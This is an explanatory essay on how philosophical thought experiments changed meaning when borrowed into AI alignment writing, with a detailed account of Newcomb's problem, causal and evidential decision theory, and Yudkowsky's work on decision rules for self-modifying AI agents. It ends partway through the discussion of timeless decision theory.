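# How philosophical thought experiments changed meaning in AI alignment

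## What a thought experiment is for and how its meaning can change

In a thought experiment, an author describes an imagined case and uses a judgement about it to support or undermine a general claim. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space is infinite by imagining someone throwing a spear at its supposed edge. If the spear flies on, that was not the edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond must have stopped it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) uses the case to show both the appeal of the method and its weakness. Lucretius had not considered that space could be finite and still have no edge, much as a circle has a definite length but no end.

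Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, took many of their standard examples from philosophy. These include Newcomb's problem (a choice that somebody has already predicted), Parfit's desert case (a stranded traveller whose rescuer has to believe a promise), the experience machine (a device that supplies any experience you like), the trolley problem (a runaway trolley that will kill either five people or one) and the veil of ignorance (a choice of principles by people who do not know their place in society). Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous payoff that is very unlikely to arrive, began in a blog post about AI design and later entered academic philosophy. The scenario, the question or the conclusion often changed when an example moved between fields, and readers can easily miss the change because the name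 stayed the same.

### The parts of a thought experiment

Judith Jarvis Thomson's violinist thought experiment, from 1971, is short enough to examine part by part. You wake to find that a society of music lovers has connected your body to that of a famous violinist, who is unconscious. Only you can keep him alive, and he will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson asks whether it is permissible to disconnect yourself.

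Some of the scenario's details are stipulations, which a reader has to take as given: nobody else can help, and the violinist is innocent. Someone who replies that the music lovers should look for another donor has not answered the question. The verdict is the judgement the argument relies on, which here is that you may disconnect, although staying would be generous. The target claim is the general claim that the author built the case to support or attack. On the usual reading, Thomson's target is the claim that one person's right to life always outweighs another person's right to decide what happens to their own body. If the verdict is right, that claim is false, and a common argument against abortion loses a premise. Thomson grants for the sake of argument that a fetus has a right to life, though she does not believe it and tells her readers so.

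Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, distinguishes a "core" thought experiment, made up of the scenario, the question and the answer, from an "extended" one, which adds the reasoning from the answer to a conclusion about some target. The distinction is useful here because someone who borrows a thought experiment can keep the core and attach a different argument to it. Philosophers also do this with each other's thought experiments. Some, for example, read the violinist case as an attack on a narrower assumption, that a right to life includes a right to whatever keeps you alive.

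Not everyone agrees on what makes two thought experiments the same. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) analyzes John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 attack on the idea that running the right program amounts to understanding. The paper puts the thought experimenter's proposition before the imagined setting, so an old scenario with a new proposition looks like a new thought experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting puzzle. If every new argument makes a new thought experiment, then people who dispute "the same" case are discussing different ones, and if one case can carry many arguments, it is hard to maintain that a thought experiment is just an argument. One can trace a borrowed case without solving this puzzle, as long as one keeps track of which part changed.

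### Five kinds of change

The simplest change is an edit to the scenario. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show host hides a prize behind one of three doors. You pick a door, the host opens a different door that is empty, and you may then switch. Many people think that switching makes no difference. Stoner and Swartwood recommend imagining a hundred doors, of which the host opens ninety-eight (*In Defense of the Trolley Method*, 2025). Your first guess was almost certainly wrong, so the prize is almost certainly behind the other closed door. Switching wins 99 times in 100 with a hundred doors and, by the same reasoning, 2 times in 3 with three. The edit changes the numbers and makes the same point easier to see.

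Someone who borrows a thought experiment can also keep the scenario but change the question. Brun, following the philosopher Tamar Gendler, observes that scientists mostly use thought experiments to ask what would happen, whereas ethicists use them to ask how to evaluate what would happen. The question can therefore change without anyone saying so when a case moves from one discipline to another. Experimental philosophers, for instance, study how people's answers to a moral case vary with culture or background, but a survey of who thinks it is permissible to leave the violinist is not by itself an argument that leaving is permissible.

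The ticking bomb is a thought experiment whose target claim was replaced. A terrorist has hidden a bomb that will kill thousands, and we know that only torture will reveal how to defuse it. Henry Shue used the case in 1978 to show that torture is permissible in some possible, exceptional circumstances. Campaigners in politics and the media later used it to argue for torture as a practice.

Sometimes the verdict on a thought experiment reverses. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. When she first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn something new, and Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. Daniel Dennett gave Mary a bright blue banana instead. In his version, she immediately objects that someone is tricking her, because a person who knew every physical fact about colour would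 know what a yellow banana should look like. She learns nothing, so Jackson's conclusion does not follow. Dennett had to change the scenario to reach the opposite verdict, so the scenario and the verdict can change together.

Lastly, people can keep using a thought experiment's name without its argument. Erwin Schrödinger described his cat in 1935 as an objection to Niels Bohr's reading of quantum theory. He argued that something must be wrong with that reading if it leaves a cat in a mixture of living and dead. People now use "Schrödinger's cat" for almost anything undecided, and they often think Schrödinger endorsed the conclusion he found intolerable.

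None of these changes is an error in itself, as the hundred doors example shows. Whether a change helped depends on whether the new argument works on its own terms, whether it relies on the authority of a source that does not support it, and whether it leaves unstated an assumption that the source made explicit. The political use of the ticking bomb does badly on all three. It moves from "permissible in this case" to "an option governments should have", which requires the further premise that real interrogators are in much the same position. The scenario cannot establish that premise. Shue's use of the case supports only the claim about exceptional circumstances. People who make the political argument also tend not to mention its most important stipulation, that we *know* torture is the only way.

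Peter Singer's drowning child is a more mixed example. In 1972 Singer wrote that we ought to prevent very bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He defended this principle separately and used the rescue of a child from a pond to illustrate it. Many later readers treat the pond as evidence: you ought to save the child, distant poverty is relevantly similar, so you ought to give. That may be a good argument, but readers can't cite Singer in support of it because, as Brun points out, he regards intuitions of this sort as dubious evidence. Whether an argument is sound is therefore a separate question from whether the thought experiment's author supports it.

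### Alignment, expected utility and where the borrowing took place

Definitions of alignment vary. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, describes it as the challenge of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests. This is broader than getting them to pursue what their designers or users intend, because a system that does what its designers intend is not aligned in this sense when they want something bad.

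Much early writing on alignment pictured an advanced AI as an agent that maximises expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a driver might value arriving early at 10, on time at 7 and late at 2. The long road always gets her there on time, while the short road gets her there early three-quarters of the time and late the rest.

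Short road: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8

Long road: 1 × 7 = 7

The rule favours the short road. Risk analysts similarly multiply the size of a loss by its probability. The arithmetic does not determine which probabilities the driver should use, or how far she should trust them when they are tiny and the stakes are huge. Several of the borrowed cases depend on these questions.

The borrowing took place in a small, overlapping circle. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a blog that started in 2006, and LessWrong grew out of it in 2009. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which he co-founded in 2000 and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2005 until it closed in 2024. In *Richard Ngo's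 Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo cites early LessWrong and FHI as places that strongly encouraged unusual thinking. A philosopher's example could spread in this circle through a blog post, which readers could comment on but no referee had to check against the original paper.

### The dispute over imagined cases in AI safety

The best-known argument for reasoning about imaginary AI systems, and not only studying real ones, comes from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022), in the blog series *More Is Different for AI*. He argues that machine learning systems have repeatedly changed in kind as they grew, so anyone who only extends present trends will miss things. Comparing them with humans helps a little but can lead us to see human traits that are not there. Thought experiments offer a third point of reference. One approach is to consider what a perfect optimiser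 would do in some situation, which leads to cases like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that is asked to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into paperclip factories.

Steinhardt also gives less fanciful examples. Training a language model to produce probable text does nothing to favour truth over a popular falsehood, and researchers reported such imitative falsehoods in 2021. Power is useful for many different goals, so one would expect an ideal optimiser to seek it, and a theorem published the same year confirmed this for optimal policies. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because both papers were already out when Steinhardt wrote and he was not forecasting either result. The theorem also doesn't establish what trained networks do. One reader of the series objected that its evidence for sudden qualitative changes came from observing real systems, not from philosophy.

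Steinhardt concedes that thought experiments have limits. An ideal optimiser leaves out most of what we know about neural networks, such as their tendency to generalise in natural ways. Early thought experiments pictured one AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expected many systems with a range of abilities. He also thinks that well-chosen experiments on current systems can tell us a lot about future ones, which is his main disagreement with what his introduction to the series calls the "Philosophy" approach. In *Anchor Weights for ML* (2022), he gives a weight of 4 to current machine learning, 3 to complex systems such as brains and economies, and 2 to thought experiments. He would accept swapping the weights for current systems and thought experiments, but calls a ratio of five to one in either direction indefensible. A commenter replied that such weights mean little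 without a specific question, since future systems will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. That objection seems right, and the weights are more useful as a description of Steinhardt's attitude than as a method.

Philosophers have argued for decades about how far to trust judgements on unrealistic cases. In 1988, Kathleen Wilkes argued that stories about people who split in two like amoebas leave out the background we would need to judge them, and that philosophers should keep to science fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that physicists learn a great deal by asking what would happen if gravity followed a different law. Brun offers a more exact criterion, which is that an unrealistic case becomes unreliable when its unrealistic features take away the resources we need to answer the question. By that standard, the paperclip maximiser works fairly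 well as a puzzle about optimisation, because we can work out what produces the most paperclips without any special intuition. But we cannot find out whether a real system would resemble the optimiser just by reflecting on the case.

The most recent defence of imagined cases is of limited help to Steinhardt. Guy Crain had complained that trolley cases are nothing like real decisions. Stoner and Swartwood answer that philosophers use these cases to test a specific belief, much as a drug trial tests a drug without imitating a visit to the doctor, and that it is a mistake to treat them as models of real decisions. Steinhardt, however, does use his thought experiments as models, because he wants them to indicate how future systems will behave. He therefore needs a defence of idealisation, of the kind a physicist would give for a frictionless plane, and whether it succeeds depends on how well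 the ideal fits the real systems.

Another complaint is that the field's vocabulary assumes conclusions nobody has argued for. Alex Turner, whose own work on power-seeking supplied one of Steinhardt's examples, made this complaint in *Dreams of AI alignment* in 2024 about names such as "reward", "agent" and "optimal". He took the point from an old memo on AI programming, which said that a researcher who calls a piece of code UNDERSTAND has assumed what they need to show, and should call it G0034 and see whether anyone is still convinced. "Reward" is the number a learning system is trained to increase, but the word sounds like something the system wants. Turner thinks that a lot of the case for expecting AI accidents rests on such word games, and that he lost about 3,000 hours of his own life to them.

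Several commenters agreed that there was a danger but rejected the conclusion. One claimed that you could replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" in the researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known argument about AI takeover and lose nothing. Turner disagreed, saying that without the word it is harder to justify singling out particular guesses about what a trained system will pursue. Another commenter proposed scrutinizing arguments and objecting to the language only when someone reasons badly with it. A fair way to settle such disputes, case by case, is to replace the suggestive term with a literal description and check whether the step in the argument still follows.

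A vivid scenario can also make a premise easy to miss. In *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety*, McDonald worries that newcomers hear Bostrom's paperclip story as one about a machine that turns evil, because they miss its assumption that intelligence need not bring human values with it. He suggests starting from a real case. Staff at the Puy du Fou park in France trained six rooks to drop litter into a box in exchange for food, and some of the birds began dropping in bits of wood. Nobody would call the birds wicked or expect them to share our idea of rubbish. The story is clearer than Bostrom's but proves less because, as McDonald admits, one has to add the premise about intelligence and values before applying it to anything more intelligent than a rook.

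In *AI going rogue?*, the broadest recent criticism, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims with little support, and definitions of AI that assumed consciousness or human-like motives. They also draw on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's complaint about "if and then" reasoning, in which an author imagines that something might happen and soon writes as if it demanded action now. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* records a related objection, that hypothetical disasters take attention away from present harms. This objection is about priorities and could hold even if every thought experiment in the field were sound. Bareis and colleagues address the quality of the reasoning more directly, but their sample comes from two academic databases, searched in September 2024, and leaves out the blogs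 where much of the borrowing happened.

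## Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two rules of choice

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend in 1963. Nozick's 1969 essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, started an argument among philosophers that is still going on.

One box holds $1,000, and a second box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the second. A being with a superb record of predicting people's choices, including yours, has already predicted what you will do. He put the million in the second box if he predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that you would take both. You know all of this. Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes are closed in Nozick's essay. Most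 later authors leave the $1,000 box open, but this does not change the problem because you know what that box holds either way.

Nozick also stipulated that the being makes his prediction by examining you some time before the choice and applying a theory of psychology to what he finds. Your later decision does not cause the earlier prediction. Nozick thought that anyone who believed in backward causation had no puzzle to solve and should take only the closed box. To close a loophole, Nozick added that the being leaves the closed box empty if he foresees that you will toss a coin.

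### The two arguments

The argument for taking only the closed box uses expected utility. Suppose that the being is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that every extra dollar is worth the same to you. Slate worked through this version in an article on Nozick's death in 2002:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

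The being does not need to be nearly this good. If he is right with probability p, the two choices have the same expected value when

p × $1,000,000 = p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000

which gives p = 0.5005. At any accuracy above 50.05%, one box has the higher expected value. The calculation does assume that he is equally good at foreseeing both choices. Slate observes that an ordinary person could be right more than 70% of the time with a crowd that mostly takes one box, simply by always predicting one box. But that person would fill the closed box for everybody, so there would be no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

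The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on the being's accuracy. The being made its prediction before you chose, so the million is either already in the closed box or not.

| | He predicted one box | He predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both pays $1,000 more in each column. An option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and the dominance principle is to choose the dominant option. Slate illustrates this by imagining that the boxes have glass backs and your wife is sitting behind them. She will want you to take both, whatever she sees inside.

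Martin Gardner presented the problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, and Nozick agreed to read the letters from readers. Nozick's report on them appeared the next year in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and 22 proposed ways to cheat or rejected the set-up. Many one-boxers thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the being. Nozick called this too simple, because a two-boxer fully expects to get $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is best.

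### What Nozick wanted to show

Nozick examined a conflict between dominance and a rule that Richard Jeffrey had set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey's rule weights each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act. Philosophers now call this rule evidential decision theory, because the probabilities reflect what your act is evidence for.

Jeffrey's rule handles cases in which dominance leads to a very bad choice. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe an extortionist who will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether the windshield ends up broken or whole, she would rather have kept her $10, so not paying dominates paying. Refusing to pay on these grounds is absurd when a new windshield costs $1,000, because whether the windshield breaks depends on whether she pays. Under Jeffrey's rule, she takes this into account by comparing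 how probable a broken windshield is if she pays with how probable it is if she doesn't.

One could repair dominance by using it only when each state of the world is equally probable whichever option you choose, and using Jeffrey's rule otherwise. In Newcomb's problem this policy favours taking one box, since a full box is far more probable given that choice. Nozick proposed the policy in his 1969 essay but rejected it because of another case. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes people in their thirties, while T did not carry the gene. Anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency towards scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. Under the policy, he should play baseball, even though his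 choice cannot affect whether he has the gene.

Nozick called that reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career affects what he should believe about his father, but not who his father is. Nozick concluded that a probabilistic link between act and state is no reason to abandon dominance unless the act influences the state. By this standard, dominance applies to Newcomb's problem too, and you should take both boxes.

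He was not very confident in this view. He doubted that he had convinced anyone who favoured one box, suspected that a proper solution would go deeper, and challenged one-boxers to explain how their case differs from the one about the disease. He also found one-boxing compelling if you know that the being is never wrong. Schmidtz and Wright disagree with that last point. They imagine a predictor who has no million to give, and a woman who tells every player this as she hands over the closed box. Every player sensibly takes the $1,000, so the predictor is always right.

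Nozick's target was the claim that a rational person can always follow both rules. The case refutes that claim whether you would take one box or both, because the rules conflict either way. Thomson's violinist case, by contrast, works only if readers agree that you may disconnect yourself. Philosophers soon began using Newcomb's problem to decide which rule is correct, and for that purpose it mattered a great deal which choice readers thought was right.

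### Causal decision theory

Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, recalled that it had not occurred to him to build complete rival theories on his distinction between influence and evidence. Robert Stalnaker sketched one in May 1972, in a short letter that reached print as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). He proposed to keep the principle of maximising expected utility but change the probabilities in it. Where Jeffrey used the probability of an outcome given the act, Stalnaker used the probability that the outcome *would* result if you performed the act:

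U(A) = P(if I did A, S₁ would result) × U(S₁) + ... + P(if I did A, Sₙ would result) × U(Sₙ)

Let q be your probability that the million is already in the closed box. Your choice cannot change what is in the box, so q is the same for both options.

One box: q × $1,000,000

Two boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever q is, so expected utility and dominance agree again. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would treat the evidence an act provides as a reason to perform it. He also accepted, though it sounds odd at first, that after taking both boxes you should bet that you won't get the million, but shouldn't see this as a reason to wish you had chosen differently. A different choice would have changed only the fair odds on the bet.

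Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they distinguished an act's value as news from its effectiveness in bringing about what you want, and argued that a rational choice maximises effectiveness. This rule, causal decision theory, weighs outcomes only by what the act would bring about. Lewis and Brian Skyrms produced versions that assign a probability to each possible way outcomes might depend on your acts, instead of using Stalnaker's "if I did A" probabilities. All of these versions lead to the same choice in ordinary cases, including Newcomb's problem.

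Medical cases have probably done more than the two boxes to persuade people of causal decision theory. The best known comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who suggested that a gene might cause both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but suppose Fisher had been right. Smoking would then be evidence that you had the gene, but it wouldn't harm you, and someone who enjoyed it would have no medical reason to stop. Jeffrey's rule, applied mechanically, still recommends quitting. Stalnaker's letter adds a smoker who thinks the genetic and causal explanations are equally likely. On Stalnaker's formula, only the chance that smoking causes cancer counts against smoking.

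Defenders of evidential decision theory have a good reply to these cases. If the gene works by making you want to smoke, you can notice the desire before you decide. Once you have taken the desire into account, smoking is no further evidence about your genes, and Jeffrey's rule lets you smoke. Nozick had conceded in a footnote about his own example that a *preference* for academic life should be as strong a sign of the gene as choosing it, so choosing baseball would not even give the man evidence of a better outlook.

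Ellery Eells extended the reply by arguing that your beliefs and desires are the common cause of your choice and the being's prediction, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry. If you know your beliefs and desires, your choice provides no extra evidence about the closed box, and evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes. But this relies on your knowing your own mind about as well as the being does. If his examination picks up something you miss, your choice can still give you evidence about the closed box, and the conflict returns. Jeffrey never defended one-boxing on the basis of his own theory. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in a reissue of Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality*, Jeffrey thought that causal decision theory gave the right answer.

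### The prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem

In 1979 Lewis argued that Newcomb problems are common, because the prisoner's dilemma is one. If so, what we would do in them matters even if nobody ever meets a being that can predict our choices. In his version, two prisoners in separate cells may each take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* leaves his $1,000. If both leave the money, they get $1,000,000 each. If both take it, they get $1,000 each. If only one takes it, he gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

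Each prisoner faces the payoff table above, with the partner's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis then had to show that the problem does not require the being. He argued that it requires only some process that your choice does not influence and whose result tends to match your choice. Your partner can provide that process, because one way to predict what you will do is to put a similar person in a similar situation and watch him. He need not be a perfect replica, since at these stakes the two theories disagree whenever he is more than 50.05% likely to choose as you do.

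If Lewis is right, a one-boxer who relies on expected utility should also cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with a partner who thinks as she does, though she cannot affect him. A two-boxer should defect even against her psychological twin, knowing that the twin will almost certainly defect too and that each will get $1,000 instead of a million. José Luis Bermúdez has disputed Lewis's argument, and Céspedes (2013) defends it in *There are replicas and replicas*. The argument is most convincing when the players know that they are alike. A prisoner who has no idea how his partner thinks learns nothing about him from his own choice, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend defection.

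### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often object that two-boxers end up with less money. If the predictor is 99% accurate, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Two-boxers can work this out in advance, so one-boxers ask how the two-boxers' rule can be the rational one.

Lewis answered in 1981 in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. The closed box was already empty when they chose, so the most anyone could have got was $1,000, and they got it. The million was "reserved for the irrational". He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that someone who is good at predicting irrationality, and rewards it well, will make irrational people rich. Lewis added that "pre-rewarded" would be more accurate, since the money is in place before the irrational act.

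This defends two-boxing against the objection, but it gives a one-boxer no reason to change her mind, because she denies that her choice is irrational. Adam Bales similarly argues in *Richness and rationality* that the objection does not resolve the debate. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow tries to strengthen the causal side by proposing that rationality shows in the wealth people create over the long run rather than in the wealth they end up with. A two-boxer adds $1,000 to whatever the closed box holds, while a one-boxer leaves that $1,000 behind, even though she usually finds much more money in the closed box.

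Causal decision theorists concede part of the objection. They agree that if you could change your character before the being examines you, it would be wise to become a one-boxer. Nozick made the point with imaginary pills that convert people to one rule or the other. In a world full of high-paying Newcomb problems, someone following causal decision theory would take the evidential pill. Defenders of the theory still maintain that taking one box is irrational, even for someone who was wise to acquire the disposition. Derek Parfit explored this combination of wise disposition and irrational act in much more detail.

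Causal decision theory also has problems. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, discusses a case by Andy Egan in which you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like them all dead, unless you are one yourself. You are also virtually certain that only a psychopath would press the button. Wedgwood values pressing at +10 if you are not a psychopath and −90 if you are, and not pressing at 0. If you now think there is a 5% chance that you are a psychopath, the causal calculation gives 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so causal decision theory recommends pressing. Yet as you reach for the button, you become almost sure that you are about to kill yourself. Evidential decision theory recommends not pressing, and most readers will probably agree.

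Spencer and Wells describe a reliable predictor who likes to frustrate people. He lets you take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, A and B, which hold $100 between them. If he predicted that you would take A, the $100 is in B, and if he predicted B, it is in A. If he predicted the envelope, each box holds $50. You can't affect what is in the boxes, and since they hold $100 in total, at least one must have a causal expected value of $50 or more. Causal decision theory therefore never recommends the envelope. But whichever box you choose will probably be empty, and Spencer and Wells think you should take the $40.

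Wedgwood, Spencer and Wells favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they reject the usual causal rule and look for a better reason to two-box. Others, including the AI researchers who devised functional decision theory, have looked for a new rule that supports one-boxing without the baseball player's reasoning. So someone can favor either choice without accepting either of the two classic theories.

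### Nozick's change of mind

By 1991 Nozick no longer thought either rule was adequate alone. He set out his new view in the lectures and in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He had noticed that hardly anyone had varied the amount in the open box. If the dominance argument is right, you should take both boxes even when the open one holds a single cent. If the expected-utility argument is right and the being is 99% accurate, you should take only the closed box as long as the open one holds less than $980,000. Few people are comfortable following either argument that far. Many two-boxers switch when the open box holds only $1, and many one-boxers switch when it holds $900,000.

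Nozick took this to show that nobody has complete confidence in either argument. He proposed that people should choose the act with the highest "decision-value", a weighted sum of its causal and evidential expected utilities:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A)

The weights Wc and We could represent only your uncertainty about which theory is right. Nozick went further and suggested that both kinds of reason are legitimate, so even a perfectly informed person would give some weight to each. In 1969 he had thought it absurd to give any weight to what an act indicates but does not cause.

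The formula does predict that people will switch, but the weights it implies are awkward for him. If the weights add up to 1 and the being is 99% accurate, taking one box has the higher decision-value whenever We, the weight on evidential reasoning, is greater than the sum in the open box divided by $980,000. With $1,000 in the open box, a weight of about one in a thousand is enough. Someone who takes both boxes in the original problem must therefore give evidential reasoning almost no weight, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it should matter to her decision.

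Schmidtz and Wright's account of one-boxing suggests another explanation. They think people find it hard to believe Nozick's stipulation that the choice doesn't affect the closed box, and that a million dollars is a lot to stake on his word. A strict causal decision theorist can act on that doubt too. If she thinks there is even a 1 in 500 chance that her choice determines the prediction, taking one box is better on average, because it gains her $999,000 if her choice does determine the prediction and costs her $1,000 if it doesn't. Her reluctance to take both boxes for an extra dollar may show only that she doesn't fully accept the set-up.

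### What philosophers choose

For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, the latest large survey of the profession, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, of whom 1,071 gave an opinion on Newcomb's problem. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 31% accepting or leaning towards one box and 39% two boxes. The rest gave another answer, such as being undecided. For the previous survey, in 2009, Hicks's *What philosophers believe today* lists 21.3% for one box, 31.4% for two and 47.4% for "other". The apparent rise in support for both choices is misleading, because the 2020 percentages leave out people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

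Specialists lean much more heavily toward taking both boxes. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered in 2020, 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one. They know the arguments best, which is some reason to take their majority seriously. But they learned the subject from a literature in which causal decision theory was developed partly to justify taking both boxes, and people who found that answer absurd may have been less inclined to join the field.

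## Newcomb's problem as a test for designing AI agents

Nozick used Newcomb's problem to show that two principles of choice conflict. Yudkowsky used it differently in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a January 2008 post on Overcoming Bias. He was working on AI systems that can rewrite their own code and wanted to know what decision rule such a system should follow.

Over the next nine years, he and others around LessWrong and MIRI changed Nozick's question from which act is rational to which algorithm to build. They replaced his predictor, which applied a theory of psychology, with one that could read the agent's code or run a copy of it. They also turned the conflict between principles into a test, scored by how much money the agent ends up with.

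### From Nozick's being to Omega

The predictor in Nozick's original formulation is an unnamed being, though Nozick remarks in brackets that one might tell a science-fiction story about a visitor from another planet. Yudkowsky's predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right on all 100 observed occasions. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, mistakenly presents a version with "an alien named Omega" as "the original formulation".

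Renaming the predictor and making it an alien does not affect the argument, but dropping Nozick's rule against tossing a coin does. Arbital argues that the payoff should depend on what you choose, not on how you choose it, so it drops the rule and suggests an Omega that can predict coin tosses. Anyone comparing algorithms by their winnings needs this change, because a predictor that penalises one method of deciding does not give every algorithm the same test.

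The predictor's method also changed. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assumes that the predictor builds a representation of the agent, which might be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. This makes the predictor's 99% accuracy, the least believable part of the story, much easier to accept. Nobody can predict a stranger's choices that well, but anyone who has a program's code and inputs can run the program to see what it does.

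### Winning as the criterion

In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that "Rational agents should WIN". He proposed starting with the agents who leave with the most money and working out from them what counts as reasonable, instead of first defining a reasonable choice and then explaining why the people who make it end up with less money.

Lewis had replied to this kind of argument that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky answered that Omega pays everyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. A being that paid people for having a certain gene, or for picking whichever option came last in the alphabet, would be rewarding something other than a choice.

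Yudkowsky also discussed a dialogue by James Joyce, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory. In it, Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and admits that she wishes she were like Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Joyce thought Rachel's position was consistent, because she wishes she had Irene's options but doesn't endorse Irene's choice. Yudkowsky thought that the only thing Rachel envies about Irene is her choice, so Rachel should simply make the same one.

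This is a good reply to someone who thinks that rational people sometimes have to accept losing. It is less effective against Joyce, who can answer, as Lewis did, that Rachel never had a chance at the million. Causal decision theorists also want to win, but they disagree about how much could be won. Yudkowsky said that he had not given a knockdown criticism of causal decision theory, which would take a book or a PhD thesis.

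### Why a causal agent would rewrite itself

Yudkowsky's argument about AI is stronger because it uses causal decision theory's own standard. Suppose an AI follows causal decision theory and can edit its code today. Tomorrow a predictor with 99% accuracy will inspect the code, fill the boxes and let the AI choose.

Leave the code alone: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Rewrite it to take one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

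A program that can edit its own source code today can affect tomorrow's prediction, so causal decision theory recommends that it edit itself to take only one box. Such a program can easily bind itself in advance, which humans find hard to do.

The argument shows only that the AI would rewrite itself to take one box when a predictor inspects its code after the edit. If the predictor inspected the code before the edit, the edit cannot change the prediction, so the AI will still want to take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and they object that under causal decision theory, an agent should abandon the theory for future problems but keep it for present ones. Joyce and some other causal decision theorists accept this inconsistency over time and do not consider it irrational.

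*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes the designer's question precise by treating the agent's decision theory as a variable that someone can set from outside. Let c be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if the agent runs causal decision theory, and e the same probability if it runs evidential decision theory. With the usual sums, and a predictor accurate enough that the evidential agent takes one box, the average winnings are:

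Causal: $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000,000

Evidential: (1 − e) × $1,000,000

The evidential agent, which takes one box, does better on average than the causal agent, which takes both, if the predictor is more than 0.1 percentage points more likely to fill the opaque box for it. If the agent's theory fully determines the prediction, the evidential agent gets $999,000 more. If the theory has no effect on the prediction, perhaps because the predictor relies on something else, the causal agent gets $1,000 more. A designer therefore has to find out whether the choice of theory influences the prediction. This is an ordinary causal question, so even a designer who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can answer it and then build a machine that takes one.

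### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky mentioned in 2008 that he had worked out a theory, but he did not set it out in full until *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). There he took up Nozick's challenge to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from the case of the would-be scholar and the fatal gene.

Yudkowsky's version of that case involves chewing gum. A gene makes people more likely to die of throat abscesses and more likely to chew gum, but chewing gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing is therefore evidence that a person has the gene, even though it lowers the risk of death. A causal decision theorist who could bind herself in advance would commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but she would have no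 reason to commit to giving up gum, because she already has the gene or doesn't. Yudkowsky concluded that the two problems have different structures.

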